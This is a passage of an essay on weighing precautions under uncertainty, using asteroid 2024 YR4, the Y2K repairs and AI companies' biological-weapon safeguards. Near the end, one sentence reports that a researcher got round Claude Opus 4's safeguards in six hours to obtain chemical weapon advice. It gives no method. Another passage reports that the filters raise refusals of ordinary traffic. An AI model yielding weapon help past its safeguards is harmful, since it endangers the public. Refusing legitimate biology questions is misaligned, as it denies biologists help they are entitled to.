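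Astronomers could even see the rise coming. In January Davide Farnocchia, who calculates asteroid orbits for NASA, estimated a 70% chance that the probability would pass 1%. It might seem that he should have raised the estimate straight away. But a likely small rise can balance a less likely fall to nothing. For example, a probability of 0.8% might have a 70% chance of rising to 1.14% and a 30% chance of falling to zero, and these average 0.8%. (A 70% chance of passing 1% does require a current probability of at least 0.7%. The three centres' estimates later in January ran from 0.5% to 0.99%, so Farnocchia's forecast may have been a little high.)

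By the same reasoning, about 97% of asteroids that reach 3.1% should later drop to zero. The drop in February was therefore not evidence that astronomers had exaggerated the danger, but it doesn't prove that 3.1% was the right figure. On the day of the peak, ESA's figure was 2.8% and the Italian centre's was 2.3%, and a single miss can't show which centre was best calibrated.

### What the planners did in the meantime

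By the time the space agencies met on 5 February, the asteroid had satisfied their conditions for planning a mission, but they decided that it was too early to recommend one. Telescopes could follow the asteroid until April or May, and its orbit would be much clearer by then. The observations were valuable because they could make a very expensive mission unnecessary, and waiting for them would lose little time.

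Waiting longer would have been dangerous. If the asteroid had faded from view with a serious chance of impact remaining, astronomers would not have had another good look until 2028, with only four years left. Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth's Defenses* describes the options specialists considered. They checked several spacecraft already in flight, but none was suitable for inspecting the asteroid. Ramming it with a spacecraft would nudge it off course, but in simulations a single craft needed ten years to move a 90-metre asteroid far enough, and fewer than eight years remained. They also discussed breaking it up with a nuclear explosion, evacuating the area or, if it was small and heading for open ocean, doing nothing.

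So some people were working out how to destroy an asteroid that they thought was about 97% likely to miss. NASA chose not to publicise this work, or a map of the places at risk, while the probability of impact was so low. One amateur published a reasonably accurate map of the possible impact zone, and a newspaper redrew it to include several countries that had not been on it. NASA's caution also had a drawback. Borzych notes that because ESA released information sooner, a few news outlets mistakenly thought NASA was not involved.

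The review also found that the agencies' exercises had taught them to start planning too soon. There, teams began planning how to stop an asteroid once it reached level 1 on the Torino scale, which rates impact hazards from 0 to 10. Real asteroids reach level 1 two or three times a year and usually drop back quickly, so Borzych recommends changing the exercises. But Brent Barbee, who led NASA's study of possible missions, said that speed would have mattered if an asteroid near the upper end of the size range had faded from view with a 10% or higher chance of impact. His group calculated that a spacecraft launched in December 2025 could have reached the actual asteroid in early 2027, but he added that nobody could currently build one that quickly.

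The Arecibo radar telescope in Puerto Rico, which collapsed in 2020, could have measured the asteroid's orbit within about a week of its discovery, with a precision that optical telescopes took months to reach. The operators of the remaining radar, at Goldstone in California, did not learn in time that the asteroid mattered. Borzych therefore wants earlier automatic alerts to the people who can measure an asteroid while it is close, and a slower start on planning to stop it. These recommendations are compatible because observing an asteroid costs much less than a mission to stop it.

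As the chance of hitting the Earth vanished, the chance of hitting the Moon rose from 0.8% on 19 February 2025 to 4.3% by June. Neither IAWN nor NASA's planetary defence office is instructed to monitor impacts on the Moon. In February 2026 astronomers used the James Webb Space Telescope to observe the asteroid again, by then so faint that no other telescope could see it. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) reports that the asteroid will pass 22,900 km from the Moon, give or take 800 km. NASA (2026) explained that its knowledge of the orbit had improved and that the orbit had not shifted. The new observations also ruled out any impact on the Earth in the next 100 years.

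If a spacecraft had pushed the asteroid aside, astronomers could still have used the earlier measurements to work out where it would otherwise have gone. People trying to judge the Y2K repairs have had no comparably easy way to work out what would have happened without them.

### Why a quiet New Year proved so little

Early programmers wrote years with two digits to save expensive memory, so 1998 became 98 and software might read 2000 as 1900. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, recalls fears that electricity and water would fail and that bank account records would disappear. American government and business spent about $100 billion on checks and repairs, and estimates of worldwide spending run as high as $500 billion.

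When 2000 arrived, hundreds of computer problems appeared, but none caused serious disruption, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Some credit card companies billed customers twice, some Medicare payments were late, and several places had trouble with the 911 emergency line. Supporters of the repairs took this as proof that the work had succeeded, while sceptics took it as proof that the repairs had been unnecessary.

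Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, shows why both could stay so confident. Suppose someone in 1998 thought there was a 50% chance that Y2K was a real hazard, meaning that it had a 90% chance of causing a disaster if nobody repaired anything. If the bug was harmless, a quiet New Year was certain.

Without repairs, a real hazard would lead to a quiet New Year only 10% of the time, while a harmless bug always would. If the hazard had a 50% chance of being real beforehand, the probability that it was real after a quiet New Year is 0.5 × 0.1 divided by (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1), or 9%. If repairs would prevent 95% of disasters, the chance of a disaster from a real hazard falls from 90% to 4.5%, so a quiet New Year would follow 95.5% of the time. The probability that the hazard was real is then 0.5 × 0.955 divided by (0.5 × 0.955 + 0.5 × 1), or 49%. Better precautions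 therefore make a calm outcome weaker evidence about whether the hazard was real.

People who started far apart would therefore have stayed far apart. With the same repairs, someone who had been 90% sure that the hazard was real should still have been nearly 90% sure afterwards, and someone who had been 10% sure should still have been nearly 10% sure. The Australian economist John Quiggin, who argued before the date that the danger was overstated, found 25 years later that hardly anyone had changed their mind. In *Y2K*, he blames the lack of serious research. He is right that there was very little, but even careful thinkers would have learned almost nothing from the quiet night alone.

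The same difficulty protected officials from blame. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, points out that officials who recommended too much work could credit the quiet outcome to the programme, while those who recommended less would have been easy targets if a system failed. Companies in countries where people often sue for damages also had to consider how a jury might judge them. These strategic reasons to repair everything would have been just as strong if the bug had been harmless.

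### Countries and firms that did little

An uneventful outcome is much stronger evidence about a hazard where people took few precautions, so the dispute has mostly been about those places. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italians repaired only critical systems. Eastern European countries did almost nothing. Some British and American officials warned travellers to stay away from the less prepared countries, and the US and Australia planned to withdraw most of their embassy staff from some of them. Little went wrong in any of these countries, or in the many small businesses and schools that had made no repairs.

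Quiggin concludes that most of the money was wasted. He thinks governments should have repaired the few systems that had to run without interruption and fixed the others only if they failed, an approach known as "fix on failure".

The Senate committee, which had pressed for the repairs, admitted that the calm abroad was "somewhat surprising" and offered several explanations. Countries that started late could use American software tools and learn from others' mistakes, and they may have done far more in the last two months of 1999 than anyone realised. Multinational companies repaired their own foreign sites, and some organisations switched to manual working or turned their clocks back. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* adds that developing countries depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it broke.

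These explanations change how likely a quiet New Year would have been if the hazard was real. If Italy was as exposed as America and had done nothing, its escape should lower the probability of a real hazard from 50% to 9%. If late repairs and extra staff would have prevented half of the disasters, the probability falls only to 35%. If Italy also relied so much less on computers that a disaster there would have had only a 30% chance without any precautions, the probability is 46%, and Italy's escape is hardly stronger evidence against the hazard than America's.

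Adding more countries helps, but less than it seems to. Three countries like Italy, in the case where it prevented half its disasters, would bring the probability down to 14% if each had escaped independently. If all three had relied on the same American tools, they should count as closer to one country.

Quiggin has good answers to some of the committee's points. He points out that Italy had plenty of computers, and that if old software was the problem, the countries with the oldest systems should have suffered most. He also doubts that late starters could have borrowed America's work, since the official view was that vast numbers of devices had to be checked individually. If borrowing did work, he asks why Australia didn't wait and borrow too. That is a fair question about Australia, but not every country could have waited for someone else to write the tools.

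Companies also left failures unreported because they had no reason to advertise them. On an official international website, 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents, although reliable news services had found many. This weakens claims that nothing happened in the unprepared countries. But underreporting doesn't support the more frightening predictions, because no government could have hidden a week without electricity the way a firm can hide a wrong invoice.

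Accountancy Age's *World has massively overspent on millennium bug ‘hype tax’, claim researchers* reports an estimate by IDC consultants that $66 billion to $76 billion was wasted, based on interviews with 10,000 companies and comparisons with countries such as Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam. That is less than a quarter of the $320 billion that the same IDC project estimated was spent worldwide. The estimate of waste depends on how similar a Bulgarian firm's computers were to an American firm's, which is the point in dispute.

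### Evidence from before the date

Some of the best evidence about Y2K came from people who examined systems before 2000. The computer scientist Ross Anderson sat on the Y2K committee of Cambridge University, whose more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges ran everything from particle accelerators to student kitchens. In July 1998 he told university staff that there was perhaps a 5% chance of serious national disruption, such as a power cut lasting more than 48 hours, and a 20% chance that the bug would do no measurable damage. He described the 5% as a rough figure that made a contingency plan worthwhile. In 1996 he had bought a secluded country house with a well and a wood-fired stove, partly in case Y2K caused chaos.

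The departments then listed their systems and tested them or asked the suppliers about them. Three weeks before the date, Anderson (1999) reported in *The Millennium Bug* that none of the bugs found so far would have seriously harmed the university's operations, even if ignored until January. Most of the faulty machines only needed the date reset. Some, including intruder alarms and laboratory counters, would have failed, and the university replaced or patched them.

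Anderson avoided the problem with the quiet New Year by asking what each fault would have done if nobody had repaired it. It is also reassuring that the findings went against his earlier worries. But findings from a university may not apply to an electricity grid or a bank, and Anderson still thought there were risks to the economy and public safety, though in Britain they appeared to be minor. He was struck that companies such as BT and Unilever were spending more than £100 million each while their counterparts in Korea and the Czech Republic, with similar equipment, were doing nothing, and he wrote that they could not both be right.

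Similar evidence came from embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and other machines, which had inspired many of the worst predictions. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2% to 3% of these chips to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to a failure rate of 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower. Unlike the quiet New Year, the tests measured part of the hazard directly, and they did so before the outcome was known.

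In a related argument, Quiggin notes that many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and that the consultants Gartner expected 35% of Y2K failures to happen that year. No critical system had failed by then, so Quiggin thinks the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was zero. That goes a little too far. If three critical failures had been on the way, each with a 35% chance of coming in 1999, the chance of seeing none that year would still have been 27%. With ten, it would have been about 1%. The lack of critical failures in 1999 was therefore strong evidence against a large number of them but weak evidence against a few. Repairs before 1999 may also have prevented some failures.

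The Senate committee defended the spending because the evidence in 1998 and early 1999 made the threat look real and the consequences of doing nothing look too severe. The committee was right to judge the spending on what people knew at the time. But what they knew changed during 1999, and the committee's defence doesn't cover money that organisations committed after the chip tests. Some officials had doubted the danger throughout. The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* quotes the Australian Treasury's view that the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence.

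Organisations could have learned far more at little cost by keeping copies of some unrepaired programs, running them on spare machines with the clocks set forward, and recording what broke. A bank could have done this without risking customers' accounts, and its records would have shown what the repairs had prevented.

### Safeguards on AI models

AI companies face a version of this problem with biological weapons. Their models can supply a great deal of biological knowledge, and a model that could guide a person with little training through making a dangerous virus would be a serious hazard. Companies have set capability thresholds at which they will add stronger protections, but have found it hard to tell whether a model has crossed one.

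In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections that it calls AI Safety Level 3. These include tighter security against theft of the model and filters that block help with weapons. The company said it had "not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 has definitively passed" the threshold requiring them. It had clearly ruled this out for earlier models but could not do so for Claude Opus 4, so it added the protections as a precaution. It said it might remove or adjust them if further testing showed the model was below the threshold.

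OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company treated it as having "High" biological and chemical capability. It said that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". Both companies stated their uncertainty alongside the precaution, unlike Sencer's memo in 1976 and the British dossier in 2002.

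A lack of attacks will not settle whether the protections were necessary. Suppose that a dangerous model without safeguards would add 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack. Someone who thought it 50% likely that the model was dangerous should lower that only to 49.97% after a quiet year without safeguards. The calm outcome of Y2K was uninformative because repairs had been made. Here, a quiet year would be nearly uninformative even without precautions, because attacks are so rare.

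Researchers can instead give volunteers a model without its filters and measure how much it helps them. Anthropic did this before releasing Opus 4. In a small trial, people wrote plans for obtaining a biological weapon, and those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. However, a written plan falls short of a working weapon, possibly by a wide margin.

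Two studies published in early 2026 tested how much AI models help novices with biology tasks. In one, novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on written and computer-based tasks as novices without them, and they outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. In the other, 153 novices spent several weeks in a real laboratory on harmless tasks that resembled the steps for building a virus. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with AI models and 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be chance. The best estimate was that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean the models lowered the chance of success, to 2.62 times.

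The laboratory study is the closest thing to a direct test, and it is evidence against the idea that models from mid-2025 gave novices a large practical advantage. It doesn't rule out a moderate one, and so few people finished that the trial could have missed a real difference. Anthropic, which had supported laboratory research of this kind, wrote in February 2026 that the results remained ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time the work was finished. The asteroid stayed the same while astronomers measured it, but by the time a trial of an AI model is finished, more capable models are usually available.

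People who think the protections are excessive can point to the laboratory results and to the drawbacks of filters, which sometimes block legitimate questions from biologists and use computing power. In tests that Anthropic published in early 2025, an earlier version of its filters made the model refuse about 0.4 percentage points more of its ordinary traffic and used about 24% more computing power.

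Whether those costs are too high depends on the threshold for action, which could be low. Suppose that an attack would kill a million people, that a dangerous model would add 1 in 1,000 to its yearly chance, and that safeguards would remove half of the added risk. If the model is dangerous, the safeguards save an average of 500 lives a year, worth $5 billion at $10 million each. If they cost $100 million a year, they are worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 2%. The laboratory trial might reasonably lower someone's credence from 30% to 15%, but hardly to 2%. A critic would do better to dispute the 1 in 1,000 figure, which nobody has measured and which affects the result as much as the credence does.

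Other critics say that the companies did too little. About a week before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic changed its policy so that the new security standard no longer required it to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. Soon after the release, Adam Gleave, who runs the safety organisation FAR.AI, reported that a colleague had needed only six hours to get round the model's safeguards and obtain advice about a chemical weapon, though Anthropic had aimed its strictest filters mainly at biological weapons. One company's filters also don't prevent misuse of a rival's model that anyone can download and modify.

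These criticisms are compatible with the claim that the models are probably harmless. In the example, a 15% chance that the model is dangerous makes removing the first half of the risk worth $750 million a year, and removing the remaining half is worth just as much. Someone who accepted those figures could think the danger unlikely, approve of the filters and still want Anthropic to spend several times more on security.
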